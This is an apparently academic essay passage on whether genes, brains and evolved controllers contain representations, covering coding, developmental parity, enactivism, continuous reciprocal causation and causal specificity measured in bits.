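A more promising idea is that something counts as a code because of its history. Kim Sterelny's example is the snow gum, an Australian tree whose shape depends on both its genes and its exposure to snow and wind. The weather would be there anyway, whereas the genes exist because of their role in producing trees of that kind. For Sterelny, this is why the genes code for the tree's shape and the weather does not.

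Selection also makes sense of mistakes, because a gene can fail to have the effect for which it was selected. In 1995, Halder, Callaerts and Gehring transferred a gene involved in mouse eye development to fruit flies. The flies grew fruit fly eyes in odd places where the gene was active, such as in place of a leg. One might describe the gene as an instruction to "build an eye here", with the same content in both animals despite the different results.

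Wheeler argues that selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for coding. Suppose a gene for blue eyes is physically linked to a gene for a thick coat, and only the thick coat helps the animal survive. The gene for blue eyes spreads because of its neighbour, without any selection for blue eyes, and Wheeler thinks we would still say that it codes for them. This is not very convincing, because a defender of selection can answer that the gene causes blue eyes without coding for them, and that the phrase "gene for blue eyes" blurs the difference. Godfrey-Smith insists on the same difference when discussing psychologists who infer that genes code for a trait because the trait is heritable.

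The case against sufficiency is stronger. Mameli imagines a population of genetically identical butterflies. Each female remembers the taste of the plant on which she hatched and lays her eggs on plants that taste the same. One female misremembers the taste and lays on a new kind of plant, which happens to make her offspring larger and fitter. Her daughters remember the new taste correctly, and in time their descendants replace all the others. Natural selection has favoured hatching on the new plant, although no gene has changed. If a history of selection were enough for coding, the plant would code for large butterflies.

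An appeal to inheritance has similar problems. Young beavers inherit their parents' dam as well as their genes. If doctors transplanted a gene into a child to change the child's eye colour, that gene would seem to code for the new colour even though the child did not inherit it.

### Producers, consumers and arbitrary signs

Wheeler's own proposal adds two conditions to covariation. One is that an element must be arbitrary, meaning that it qualifies for its job because of the information it can carry and not because of some other physical property, such as its shape or weight. A doorstop is not arbitrary, because it has to be heavy enough to hold the door open and leave room to walk past. The neural states that guide someone in choosing a book to hold the door are arbitrary, because many different states could guide the choice, provided they carried the information that the book is heavy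 enough.

The other condition is homuncularity. A system is homuncular if we can usefully divide it into subsystems that have well-defined tasks, with some subsystems producing information that others use. The name comes from the homunculus, a little person in the head, though the subsystems need not understand anything. Order slips in a restaurant satisfy both conditions, because the waiter writes them for the cook to read, and any shorthand would work if both used it.

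Wheeler finds the same arrangement in how cells make proteins. The cell first copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. In organisms whose cells have nuclei, further machinery cuts out some pieces and joins up the rest. The result is messenger RNA. A ribosome works along it three bases at a time. Each triplet pairs with a matching triplet at one end of a small molecule called transfer RNA, and the ribosome adds the amino acid at the other end to the growing protein. There is no known chemical reason why a given triplet has to go with a given amino acid, so the triplets are arbitrary. The copying and splicing machinery produces the message, and the ribosomes and transfer RNA consume it.

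These conditions exclude some cases that arbitrariness alone would let in. Godfrey-Smith describes a plant that flowers when the days grow longer. A different signal could have triggered the flowering, and the plant can be treated as a consumer, but nothing used day length to encode an instruction to flower. Wheeler says there is no representation without a producer. When an animal's call affects how another animal develops, one animal produces the call and the other consumes it, and Wheeler accepts that such a call could code for a developmental outcome. So a representation does not have to be inside the system whose outcome it guides.

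The requirement for a producer leads Wheeler to conclude, surprisingly, that mRNA codes for proteins and DNA does not, because a cell makes its DNA by copying older DNA, which does not count as encoding. On this account DNA is more like the pattern of light on a person's retina, which is a crucial stimulus and helps to predict what the person will do. The instructions for action arise further in, where the person's goals also influence them. Similarly, in organisms whose cells have nuclei, a cell can splice the same RNA in different ways to make several proteins.

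This is less convincing for bacteria, which do not generally rework their RNA in this way. Wheeler extends the conclusion to them mainly to keep the account uniform. The remark about copying also has a problem, since a photocopied recipe is still a recipe, because somebody wrote the original. Maynard Smith thought that natural selection had in effect written the original message in DNA, and Wheeler rules this out by pointing to genes that spread without selection for their effects. Wheeler's denial that DNA codes therefore depends partly on the blue-eyes example, which a defender of selection need not accept.

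Godfrey-Smith argues that even mRNA codes only for proteins, not for traits such as eye colour, and Wheeler provisionally agrees. In Godfrey-Smith's example, someone who orders an extra-large pizza knowing that it will make the delivery late is not also ordering the restaurant to be late. Griffiths had reached a similar view in *Genetic Information* (2001), which holds that the only truth in the conventional talk of information coded in genes is the mapping from DNA bases to amino acids. If the analogy with brains holds, a neural state that codes for a muscle contraction does not automatically code for what the contraction eventually brings about.

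Wheeler and Clark's reply therefore holds in a weaker form. An inner element can still code for an outcome when there is non-trivial causal spread, but fewer elements may do so than people thought, and those that do may code for less.

### The developmental parity thesis

Some biologists and philosophers think that searching for an asymmetry is a mistake. Developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama, Griffiths and Gray did much to develop, takes the unit of evolution to be the whole life cycle, together with all the resources that rebuild it in each generation. Sterelny and Griffiths set out the reasoning in *Sex and Death* (1999). Organisms inherit more than genes. Many birds, for instance, acquire their song by hearing the adults around them. All traits also develop through the interaction of genes with other factors. Anyone who wants to give genes a special place therefore has to show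 that they direct or organise the other causes.

The developmental parity thesis is the claim that nobody can show this, because genes are not a fundamentally different kind of developmental cause from the rest. *What is the extension of the extended mind?* describes a good case for it in ants. The first workers in a new colony, which have to build much of the nest, look and behave differently from genetically identical workers that grow up later in the finished colony.

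Griffiths and Gray accept that genes and nests work in different ways, but they deny that these differences divide the causes of development into two basic kinds. It is hard to find a version of this claim that is both interesting and true. If it means only that genes need other causes, everyone already agrees. Hardly anyone will believe the stronger reading, that gravity matters to development in just the way that genes do, and the theory's defenders have called that reading a parody.

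Shea (2011), in *Developmental Systems Theory Formulated as a Claim about Inherited Representations*, proposes an intermediate view in which genes have a special role but share it with some other factors. They all carry information generated by natural selection from one generation to the next, where it guides development. Shea calls anything that does this an inherited representation.

An inherited representation must belong to a system whose function is to pass on whatever traits selection has favoured; being selected for a particular effect is not enough. Shea argues on two grounds that DNA belongs to such a system. First, cells proofread and repair their DNA. Single-celled organisms do this too, so these mechanisms do not exist just to keep the cells of a multicellular body alike. Second, the mapping from triplets to amino acids seems to limit the damage from common copying errors, which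 tend to substitute an amino acid with similar chemical properties. If so, the mapping isn't wholly an accident of history, but it can still be arbitrary in Wheeler's sense, because the chemistry of the triplets does not dictate it.

On this account, an inherited representation has two kinds of content. For example, a gene may have spread in a dry region because it helped trees grow leaves that lose little water. It then carries both an instruction to grow such leaves and a description of the surroundings as dry. The description becomes false if the climate turns wet, and the instruction goes unfulfilled if something interferes with growth. Neither kind of content requires the gene to determine the leaf's shape by itself, so Shea's account, like Wheeler's, does not require strong instructionism.

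Shea then applies the account to the other causes of development. Chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active probably qualify, because almost all kinds of organism pass them on, and selection has probably shaped how they do it. Hermit crabs need empty shells, and primates need vitamin C in their diet, but neither the shells nor the vitamin carries a message from earlier generations. The proteins and RNA that a mother fruit fly puts into her eggs do not qualify either. They control the early layout of the embryo, but if an experimenter alters them, the effect disappears after one generation.

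Human imitation may be another case. Between the ages of about three and five, children begin to copy every detail of what an adult does, even when they can see a quicker way to the same result, whereas chimpanzees take the quicker way. The children's habit would preserve practices whose benefits no individual could check, such as a way of preparing food that prevents illness years later. Shea suggests that evolution has modified human imitation to pass on successful behaviour. If this is right, some of what guides a child's development comes from other people's behaviour and is as much a representation as a gene is.

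Godfrey-Smith doubts that there is a consumer here. A ribosome is a definite piece of machinery that reads mRNA, whereas the consumer in Shea's account is the entire process that leads from a fertilised egg to an adult. That process responds to a range of messages only over evolutionary time, since each individual has just one set of genes. Godfrey-Smith asks whether we have any reason to believe in such a consumer, other than that it would make talk of a genetic message true. Shea answers that organisms use the information in their genes much as they use information they detect around them, and that this is a reason to treat development as reading both. The similarity gives the idea some independent support, though a whole organism's development is still a much less definite reader than a ribosome.

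Shea thus holds that DNA represents something, while Wheeler holds that it does not. Both accept that a cause can be indispensable and explain a great deal without representing anything. Non-trivial causal spread shows that outside causes have this explanatory importance, but it does not settle what any of the causes represent.

### Doing without representation

Kirchhoff (2011), in *Anti-representationalism*, makes two objections to people who reject inner representation altogether. One is that the demonstrations they rely on are too weak to support a general conclusion. Brooks's robots, for instance, left planning and imagining unexplained. The other is that we need representations to distinguish activities that merely react to the immediate situation from those that involve intentionality and some independence from it. This second objection seems weaker as it stands. A concept that marks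 the difference between planning and flinching may be very useful, but a sceptic could try to mark it without representations, for example by how long past events go on affecting behaviour.

The most thorough opponents of inner representation are the radical enactivists, above all Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin. Wheeler (2015) describes their position and argues against part of it in *The Revolution will not be Optimised*. Enactivists hold that cognition unfolds in looping interactions between an active organism and its environment. Radical enactivists add that the most fundamental kinds of mind have no content, meaning that none of their states represents the world correctly or incorrectly. Their examples include the female cricket, which finds a mate by tracking the male's song, and the fine movement of a skilled human hand. They accept that people have thoughts that can be true or false, but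 regard such thoughts as a special achievement that depends on learning to use public representations.

Their case does not rely on strong instructionism, so Wheeler and Clark's reply does not affect it. The case rests on the difference between covariation and content. Something in the cricket's nervous system no doubt varies with the direction of the song, but smoke also varies with fire without representing it correctly or incorrectly. To count as a representation, the cricket's inner state would need some standard of correctness, which covariation does not supply. Most philosophers who believe in representations agree, so they look for a further ingredient.

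The disagreement is about whether anything in a cricket could be that ingredient. On accounts like Shea's, selection provides the standard, so a state that normally helps the cricket turn towards a male is in error when it turns her towards a loudspeaker. Wheeler takes the standard from each part's present role, because a part can fail to do its job in a working system whatever its history. A sceptic can reply that in both cases something has gone badly for the cricket but nothing in her was false. This reply is hard to refute, but if failing at a job never amounts to misrepresenting, it is difficult to explain how creatures without content came to produce the first public signs that had it.

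It is also unclear how much simple cases can show about minds in general. In the online discussion *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, one contributor was willing to grant that Brooks's robots have cognitive capacities without representations, but thought that nothing of great interest would follow about the central cases of cognition. Another pointed out that the robots are evidence only if they have cognitive capacities. Crickets are better evidence than robots because they are more likely to have such capacities, but they will not persuade someone who thinks that cognition requires planning.

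### A robot with two light sensors

The criteria can be applied to a definite case, a small network. In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, Cliff and Noble review several robots and simulated agents with evolved controllers. One was a simulated robot with only two light sensors, in effect a two-pixel camera. It had to reach the centre of a circular room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling. Its network evolved together with the placement of the sensors and the width of each one's field of view.

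The robot's measurement of distance depends largely on how the room is painted and how the sensors are angled. Presumably the wall fills more of a sensor's view as the robot approaches, so the signal darkens. This is non-trivial causal spread for anyone who had credited the network alone.

Covariation is easy to find in such a robot. Its sensor signals vary with its position, and many states of its network most likely do too. Selection doesn't distinguish the network from the sensors either, because the same scores shaped both. If a history of selection were enough for coding, the angle of a light sensor would code for reaching the centre of the room. Arbitrariness is also easy to find. A unit whose activity rises near the wall would work just as well if its activity fell there, provided its outgoing connections changed to match.

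Whether inner representation survives therefore depends on homuncularity. Conventional machine vision is homuncular by design. In the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, one stage finds changes of brightness in an image, a later stage works out the orientation and rough depth of surfaces, and the last builds a three-dimensional model for other processes to use. Each stage passes its result to the next. Cliff and Noble observe that engineers who divide a problem among modules need intermediate representations because the modules have to communicate. Artificial evolution selects only for behaviour and does not need modules.

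Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis of these machines that had found representations in the conventional sense of symbols forming an inner model of the world. They also complained that nobody had defined representation precisely enough to look for it among the causes inside a network. Wheeler's conditions partly supply such a definition, and they are easier to satisfy than the conventional ones, so a network without an inner model might still meet them.

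Suppose researchers found a group of units whose activity tracked the distance to the wall and that affected the wheels through only one connection. If forcing a false value onto that connection made the robot steer as if the wall were closer than it was, it would be reasonable to say that one part of the network was sending another information about distance. Now suppose that in a second robot every unit took part in both sensing and steering, so that no signal between units had a fixed function. That network would not meet Wheeler's conditions for representation. Both robots might depend equally on the black wall and the angle of their sensors, so measuring the amount of causal spread would not tell us which of them had representations.

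Simulated evolution provides some evidence on both sides of this question. In *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin simulated the evolution of neural network controllers and argue that evolved representations exist in the simplest cases of intelligent behaviour. They require the neural states to carry information about the creature's environment and to share some of its structure. Pöyhönen and a colleague, by contrast, used a simple genetic algorithm to show that evolution can produce designs that do not break down into simpler subtasks.

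Intermediate cases seem likely, and a less literal view of representation may be enough for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Arnon Levy's suggestion that talk of messages in biology is a helpful analogy. The hormone prolactin rises in pregnancy and prompts the breasts to make milk, and Levy thinks there need be no correct answer to whether it is a report of the pregnancy or an order to the glands. One could treat a signal in a half-modular network the same way. This would not satisfy someone who wants representations to explain why the robot succeeds, because an analogy plays no part in controlling the robot.

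Wheeler (2001), in *Two threats to representation*, recognises that no system will meet the homuncularity condition if what each component contributes depends heavily on the state of the others and keeps changing over time. A defence of inner representation that relies on homuncularity therefore succeeds only if biological nervous systems do not work like that.

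## When influence runs both ways without pause

The defence of inner representation against causal spread requires a system to have parts with separate jobs, some that produce information and others that use it. In some systems, such parts are hard to find. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, gives the example of ballroom dancing. A good dancer's movements continuously influence and respond to the partner's. A windsurfer and the rig affect each other in the same way. We cannot describe what one does and then how the other reacts, because each is affecting the other all the time.

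Clark calls this continuous reciprocal causation. In his definition, as summarised in Shores's *Continuous Reciprocal Causation* (2013), the behaviour of each part simultaneously affects the behaviour of the others. Wheeler (2005) also required that the parts' causal contributions be "massively context-sensitive and variable over time". Many ordinary devices meet Clark's definition but not Wheeler's. It is convenient to call any two-way influence feedback, and to keep "continuous reciprocal causation" for feedback in which each part's contribution keeps changing with the state of the others.

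Causal spread is about where the causes of a behaviour are, while continuous reciprocal causation is about whether we can separate their contributions. Either can occur without the other. The warmth of an alligator's nest is outside the egg, but the embryo presumably does little to change it, so we can easily say what the nest contributes. Conversely, two groups of neurons might influence each other so continuously that neither had a contribution of its own, even though both were inside the brain, which people already credited with the behaviour.

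Wheeler regards both causal spread and continuous reciprocal causation as threats to representation but thinks causal spread is easier to resist. On his account, a neural system that represents things must be arbitrary and homuncular, but it need only be the source of some of the behaviour's richness and flexibility. A robot that owes half its success to the position of its sensors could therefore still have inner representations. Continuous reciprocal causation is more serious because it undermines homuncularity, though Wheeler concludes only that representation faces a "stern test".

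### The centrifugal governor

Tim van Gelder made the centrifugal governor the standard example in 1995. This device keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when the load or steam pressure changes. The engine turns an upright spindle carrying two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If it slows too much, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

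The following equation describes the arms:

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing. The engine runs at speed ω, and the spindle turns n times as fast. The other constants are gravity (g), the length of the arms (l) and friction at the hinges (r). The first term is the outward push from the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is drag. A second equation gives how fast the engine's speed changes, which depends on the throttle and therefore on θ. So the arm angle and the engine speed continuously control how each other changes.

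When the spindle turns at a constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms are equal. Arms half a metre long settle at about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees at 6 radians per second.

Van Gelder argued that the idea of one thing standing for another is too simple to capture this relationship, and that, more generally, a system's interaction with the world can be "so subtle and complex as to defy description in representational terms". Equations like these would then replace talk of representations. According to Tonneau, William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the flywheel. This is natural to say because each angle above the vertical at which the arms settle corresponds to one speed. The arms lag while the speed is changing, but thermometers lag too, and we still use them to read the temperature.

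There is a better reason to doubt Bechtel's claim. *Feedback Control without Information Processing* discusses the float valve in a toilet cistern, in which rising water lifts a float that shuts off the supply. How the valve works always depends on the particular physical characteristics of its parts, not just on the information they carry. Repairing it means adjusting something physical, such as the angle of the float's arm. The governor is similar, so it seems to fail Wheeler's condition of arbitrariness. But it would fail equally if its arms controlled the valve of a different engine, with no feedback. So the governor may well contain no representations, but the two-way influence isn't the reason.

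### Two systems with the same resting point

A simpler pair of equations shows when feedback prevents us from saying what each part contributes. Suppose a system has two parts, whose states are the numbers x and y:

rate of change of x = 6 − x − y

rate of change of y = x − 2y

Each part affects the other at every moment. The system comes to rest when x is 4 and y is 2, because both rates are then zero. We can still easily say what y contributes, because each additional unit of y lowers x's rate of change by 1, whatever the value of x.

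Now keep the equation for y and change the one for x:

rate of change of x = 6 − x + y(3 − x)

This system also comes to rest with x at 4 and y at 2, but the effect of y now depends on x.

| Current value of x | Effect of one more unit of y on x's rate, first system | Effect of one more unit of y on x's rate, second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 |

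If x and y both start at 1 in the second system, y helps x rise at first but holds it back once x passes 3. Whether y increases or decreases x therefore depends on the time.

Some obvious experiments would not reveal this difference. A small increase in y at the resting point has the same immediate effect on x in both systems, and removing y's influence altogether makes x settle at 6 in both. Holding y at 5 distinguishes them, because x then settles at 1 in the first system and at 3.5 in the second.

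Even in the second system, y has a constant role if we describe it as pulling x towards 3, with a pull that grows stronger as y increases. Similarly, a thermostat connected to both a heater and a cooler sometimes warms a room and sometimes cools it, but we don't conclude that its role keeps changing. To show that a part has no constant role, one has to show that no description of this kind accounts for the variation in its effects, which is much harder than showing that the effects vary.

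A system with more parts may have no such description. If it has 20 parts that can each be high or low, the effect of any one part could differ across all 524,288 combinations of the other 19. In the worst case, the only way to describe what that part does would be to list its effect in every combination.

### The argument that some systems have no working parts

Scientists often explain a system by dividing its behaviour into simpler tasks and the system into components, then matching the tasks to the components. Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* gives the example of how mammals see edges. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified types of cell in the visual cortex, including simple cells, which respond to light at particular places on the retina. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth later showed that one can find edges by blurring an image and locating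 the sharpest changes in brightness, and that pairs of simple cells could do part of this work.

Herbert Simon classified systems by how strongly their components interact. In a decomposable system, the interactions are negligible. In a nearly decomposable one, they are weak but not negligible, so an explanation by parts is approximate but still useful. In a non-decomposable system, the activity between components is as strong as the activity within them. We usually draw the boundary of a component where interaction becomes weaker, so a non-decomposable system has no principled place to draw one. We could divide it arbitrarily, but we would struggle to say what each piece does. If this is right, continuous reciprocal causation threatens any explanation that assigns functions to parts, not only those that appeal to representation.

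Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, hold that to understand something is to be able to answer questions about what would happen if it were different. If changing one component also alters how the others affect one another, and our model leaves those alterations out, we will get the wrong answer from it. If every change spreads like this, no model that a person could use will let us answer such questions.

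One reply is that engineers build feedback into their devices and can still easily analyse them part by part. Even the governor can be analysed this way, because its arms measure the speed and its valve controls the steam however the speed and the angle vary. The strength of some effects does depend on the state of the parts. Spinning doesn't push the arms outward when they hang straight down, and at a given speed its term in the equation is greatest when they are at 45 degrees. But that single term captures the dependence.

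Another reply is that we can isolate each part's contribution by intervening. If we disconnect the arms from the throttle and hold the engine's speed constant, we can measure how the arms respond to speed alone. We can then move the throttle by hand to see how the engine responds, and combine the two results to predict what the connected system will do. This works because the arms respond to a given speed in the same way whether or not they are connected. It would work less well for dancers, since a dancer whose partner suddenly stands still will probably start doing something else.

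### Taking evolved controllers apart

Evolved controllers are a good place to look for systems without working parts, because nobody designed them to be understood. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* (2003), Randall Beer analysed a simulated agent that had evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds by moving from side to side. Successful agents scanned the object by moving back and forth repeatedly before settling beneath it or away from it. Sixteen coupled equations described the 14 units of the agent's neural network, its position and the height of the object.

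These equations describe the system completely, but it is hard to see from them why the agent scans. Zednik recounts how Beer instead treated the system as two interacting components, the agent's embodied brain and its environment. For each relative position of the agent and the object, Beer worked out the velocity the agent would eventually reach if its sensory input stayed fixed. These velocities explained the agent's actual path. The agent reversed direction when it stayed long enough in a region where the eventual velocity pointed the other way, and otherwise passed straight through. By changing the network, Beer could alter these regions and produce correct or incorrect categorisations, as the analysis predicted.

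Zednik counts this system as non-decomposable in Simon's sense, because feedback is dense both within the brain and between the brain and the environment. Yet Beer decomposed it well enough to explain its behaviour. Zednik (2011) had already suggested that explanations using the mathematics of change over time may be uniquely able to describe mechanisms with continuous reciprocal causation. This answers well the claim that such systems can't be explained by their parts, but it does less to support representation, because Beer separates the brain from its surroundings and Wheeler needs divisions within the brain.

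Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery found more structure inside the controller when they evolved circuits that steered a simulated nematode, *C. elegans*, towards a chemical source. Each circuit had one sensory cell that responded when the concentration rose, another that responded when it fell, and two motor neurons for the neck. The 77 successful circuits differed in their connections, but in all of them the cell that responded to rises made the worm line up with the source and the cell that responded to falls made it turn away. Damaging the simulated circuits also had much the same effects as damaging the corresponding cells in real worms. The worm's movements constantly changed what it sensed, but the parts of this feedback loop kept their roles. Zednik allows that the agreement among the circuits may have been an artefact of the simulation.

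Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's own example suggests the opposite. Robby is a simulated robot that collects cans on a grid of 100 squares. It has no memory and can see only its own square and the four next to it. Its controller is a list of 243 entries, each giving the move for one situation. After 800 generations of simulated evolution, the best lists began to outperform one written by a person, eventually scoring 480 points to its 440. Robby sometimes left a can where it was, as a marker, while it collected others nearby. It also followed the walls when the grid was mostly empty. These strategies share entries in the list, so neither can be altered independently, and it is very hard to predict how changing a single entry will affect the score.

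The entries in Robby's list never change during a run and do not act on one another. They depend on one another only because each move affects which situations come next. So a system can be hard to decompose even without continuous reciprocal causation among the parts of its controller. The governor is the opposite case, since it has feedback but is easy to decompose.

Evolution sometimes favours modular designs. In *Evolving Modular Genetic Regulatory Networks*, Bongard (2002) damaged parts of the evolved networks that directed the growth of simulated robots, and found that networks from successful runs were more modular than those from unsuccessful ones. But these networks directed growth, and the control of behaviour may be different.

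Di Paolo's *Evolving robust robots using homeostatic oscillators* describes a controller that looks harder to explain in terms of representation. It steered a simulated robot towards light using units that kept their average activity the same whatever input they received. Their activation therefore could not correlate directly with anything the robot sensed, and the robot's interaction with the world had to modulate it continuously. This rules out the simplest kind of inner signal, a unit that is more active when the light is closer, but still allows patterns of activity that unfold over time, which Clark thinks could also carry content.

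### How common the strong cases are

Wheeler (2001) describes the belief that biological nervous systems do not work by continuous reciprocal causation as an "empirical bet". Brains do contain a lot of feedback. Clark (1998), in *Where Brain, Body and World Collide*, reports that the macaque has about 32 visual areas with over 300 pathways between them, and that more pathways lead back towards the senses than inwards. The responses of some cells also change with attention and task. These findings make the bet riskier, but they do not show that the cells' contributions vary so much that the cells have no functions.

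Clark also describes a simple explanation by parts that turned out to be wrong. Neuroscientists used to think that a separate cluster of neurons in a monkey's motor cortex controlled each finger. Marc Schieber and Lyndon Hibbard found that moving one finger involves activity across almost the whole hand area, and that precise movements of one finger take more activity than some movements of the whole hand. Schieber suggested that the basic commands are for grasping with the whole hand, and that moving one finger requires additional neurons to keep the other fingers still. This explanation still assigns jobs to parts, although they are not the jobs an engineer would have expected.

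The most convincing examples of continuous reciprocal causation also come from a limited range of activities. In *Embodiment*, Clark mentions returning a tennis serve, during which the ball and the players keep moving and affecting one another. He contrasts this kind of coping with abstract reasoning, such as considering whether gun manufacturers should be liable for making more guns than the legal market could absorb. Someone considering that question in an armchair is not interacting with the manufacturers. But feedback among areas of the thinker's brain continues, so Wheeler's bet applies to this kind of thinking too.

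## Weighing inner against outer causes

People who agree that a behaviour has both inner and outer causes often disagree about which matter more. The developmental parity thesis does not settle this disagreement, because even causes of the same basic kind can differ in degree. Anyone who wants to rank the causes must first say in what respect they differ.

### The power switch and the tuning dial

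Causes differ in how much control they give over the outcome. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls this causal specificity, the degree to which fine-grained changes in a cause produce fine-grained changes in its effect. In Woodward's example of a radio, hearing the news depends on both the power switch and the tuning dial, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among all the stations.

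A robot's battery is like the power switch, since the robot cannot move without it, and its control network is more like the dial, since small changes to the connections can change its path in many ways. But the position of the gantry robot's receptive fields was also like the dial, because moving a field would change which shapes the robot approached. So specificity distinguishes the battery from the network, but the central processor is not always a more specific cause than factors outside it.

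Woodward also connects specificity with the ideal of one cause having one effect. A dial that changed the volume as well as the station would control the station just as finely but would be further from this ideal. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, points out that attempts to measure specificity have mostly captured only one of these two ideas, usually fine-grained control.

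### Measuring control in bits

That measure comes from Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. They used Shannon's information theory to calculate the mutual information between interventions on a cause and its effect. Roughly, this is how much less uncertain we are about the effect once we have set the cause ourselves. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of uncertainty that the answer to a yes-or-no question removes when both answers were equally likely. In its simplest form, the measure is:

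I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) p(e | ĉ) log₂ [p(e | ĉ) / p(e)]

C is the cause and E is the effect, and the sum runs over all combinations of their values. The hat means that someone sets the cause instead of observing it. p(e) is the probability of outcome e when we don't know the setting, and p(e | ĉ) is its probability when the setting is c.

Suppose the radio is on and the dial has eight equally likely settings, each with its own station. If we don't know the setting, the probability of hearing a particular station is 1/8. Once someone chooses that station's setting, the probability is 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is 8, and log₂ 8 is 3. The same is true of every setting, so the dial has 3 bits of specificity, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick out one station from eight. For a power switch that is equally likely to be on or off, the ratio is 2 and the specificity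 is 1 bit.

Without the hat, the formula would measure only correlation. If a neighbour always puts the kettle on when the news starts, we can infer from the kettle that the news is on, but boiling it at another time won't start the news. *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information in development and evolution* (Griffiths, 2017) states that the measure is zero wherever there is no causal connection, however strong the correlation. Researchers in other fields have found similar quantities useful. In interpretable machine learning, for example, the work of Griffiths and colleagues inspired a quantity called causal information gain (Simoes, 2024).

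The figure of 3 bits was for a radio that is always on. When the radio is off, the dial makes no difference to what we hear, so the dial's average specificity is lower if the radio is sometimes off. The switch's specificity also depends on how often the radio is on.

| How often the radio is on | Specificity of the switch | Specificity of the dial |
|---|---|---|
| always | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| half the time | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
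| a tenth of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.3 bits |

In the last row the switch ranks above the dial, although the radio is unchanged. This illustrates a general result proved by Griffiths and colleagues, that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. To rank a system's causes, one therefore has to say how often each state occurs, or which states one is imagining, as well as how the system works.

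Griffiths therefore distinguishes a cause's potential influence from its actual influence, which is the share of the variation in some data that the cause accounts for. While the lighting around the gantry robot was steady, it had no actual influence. It still had plenty of potential influence, since some controllers failed at night.

The biological case has the same structure as the radio example. To copy a gene into RNA, a cell needs an enzyme called RNA polymerase as well as the DNA. In Griffiths's simplified model, the enzyme is either present or absent, so it has at most 1 bit of specificity for the RNA. If all the possibilities are equally likely, DNA exceeds this once there are more than four possible sequences. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging are also specific causes. They can affect which pieces of the RNA the cell keeps, and the same measure applies to them.

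C. Kenneth Waters thinks that specificity helps to explain why biologists concentrate on DNA. Waters first sets aside causes that do not actually vary, which usually include the enzyme, and then distinguishes DNA from the remaining causes by its fine-grained influence. Farrell replies that biologists sometimes explain traits such as adult body size by genetic causes that are not specific, and sometimes by specific causes that are not genetic. Farrell suspects that the success of genetics makes specificity look more important to philosophers than it is. Genetics succeeded for many reasons, including historical and technological ones, and so the successful explanations that philosophers study often cite genes.

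A cause with few bits of specificity can still be important. The temperature of an alligator's nest can have at most 1 bit of specificity for a hatchling's sex, because there are only two sexes. That is less than the dial has for the station, but no cause of the hatchling's sex could have more. Numbers of bits are comparable only for causes of the same effect, described in the same amount of detail.

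### Marionettes and dolls

Burnston and Tramacere (2023), in *Distributed loci of control*, define a locus of control as the place, inside or outside a system, of the causes that have specific, or fine-grained, influence on what it does. Their example compares a marionette with a doll that moves by itself. If the puppeteer's hands moved slightly differently, the marionette would too, so its locus of control is external. The doll's movements depend in this way on its motor and the linkages to its limbs, so its locus of control is internal. The marionette also needs joints, and someone has to switch the doll on, but they do not count these as specific influences.

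This seems wrong about the joints. A slightly stiffer knee would make the marionette move slightly differently, which is what fine-grained influence means. The joints look like background because we imagine a single marionette and a puppeteer who could move it in many different ways. If a machine pulled the strings of twenty differently built marionettes in the same way, the differences between their movements would all come from the puppets. So the locus of control, like the number of bits, depends on which causes vary.

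A locus of control can also be distributed, meaning that inner and outer factors both have fine-grained influence and we can describe the contribution of each separately. Burnston and Tramacere suggest the example of law-making in a representative democracy, where politicians make the policies but public opinion affects which politicians are in office and what they feel safe supporting. Burnston and Tramacere think biologists are coming to agree that evolved differences between organisms have a distributed locus of control, and they want cognitive scientists to accept the same about behaviour. On their reading, classical cognitive scientists put the locus inside the mind, while enactivists put it in the environment.

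Burnston and Tramacere draw their evidence mainly from learning. In a study by Zang and colleagues, people had to find a shape among distractors. Some saw the shapes arranged around an irrelevant structure, such as a large cube. They learned to use the cube to guide their search, and did worse when the experimenters removed it, even if the shapes stayed where they were. Burnston and Tramacere take this to show that people had acquired an inner structure that went on guiding the search without the cube. But an externalist could say that people had come to depend on the cube, so this is not strong evidence of a separate inner contribution.

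Experiments on generalisation are better evidence for inner causes. In some, people use a joystick to move a cursor to a target while the experimenters push the cursor off course. After practising with a range of disturbances, people respond as well to a new one within that range as to those they practised with. They cannot have learned this response from the new disturbance, because they have not met it before. The training environment also has fine-grained influence, since practice with other disturbances would have prepared people for a different set of new ones, but it has this influence by changing the person.

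In another kind of experiment, people learned to sort computer-blended faces into two categories. The faces varied in two ways, only one of which mattered for the sorting. When the experimenters turned the boundary between the categories by 90 degrees, so that only the other kind of variation mattered, people could apply what they had learned almost at once. They could not when the boundary turned by 45 degrees and both kinds mattered. This difference is hard to explain from the faces alone, but it makes sense if people had learned to separate the two kinds of variation.

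These results support the claim that inner and outer factors make different contributions to learned behaviour. They are weaker evidence that behaviour in general has a distributed locus of control, because learning is where one would most expect the environment to have shaped an inner structure. However, Burnston and Tramacere's position is modest, since it leaves open how much each kind of factor contributes in a particular case and allows researchers to concentrate on one kind.

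### When no part has a contribution of its own

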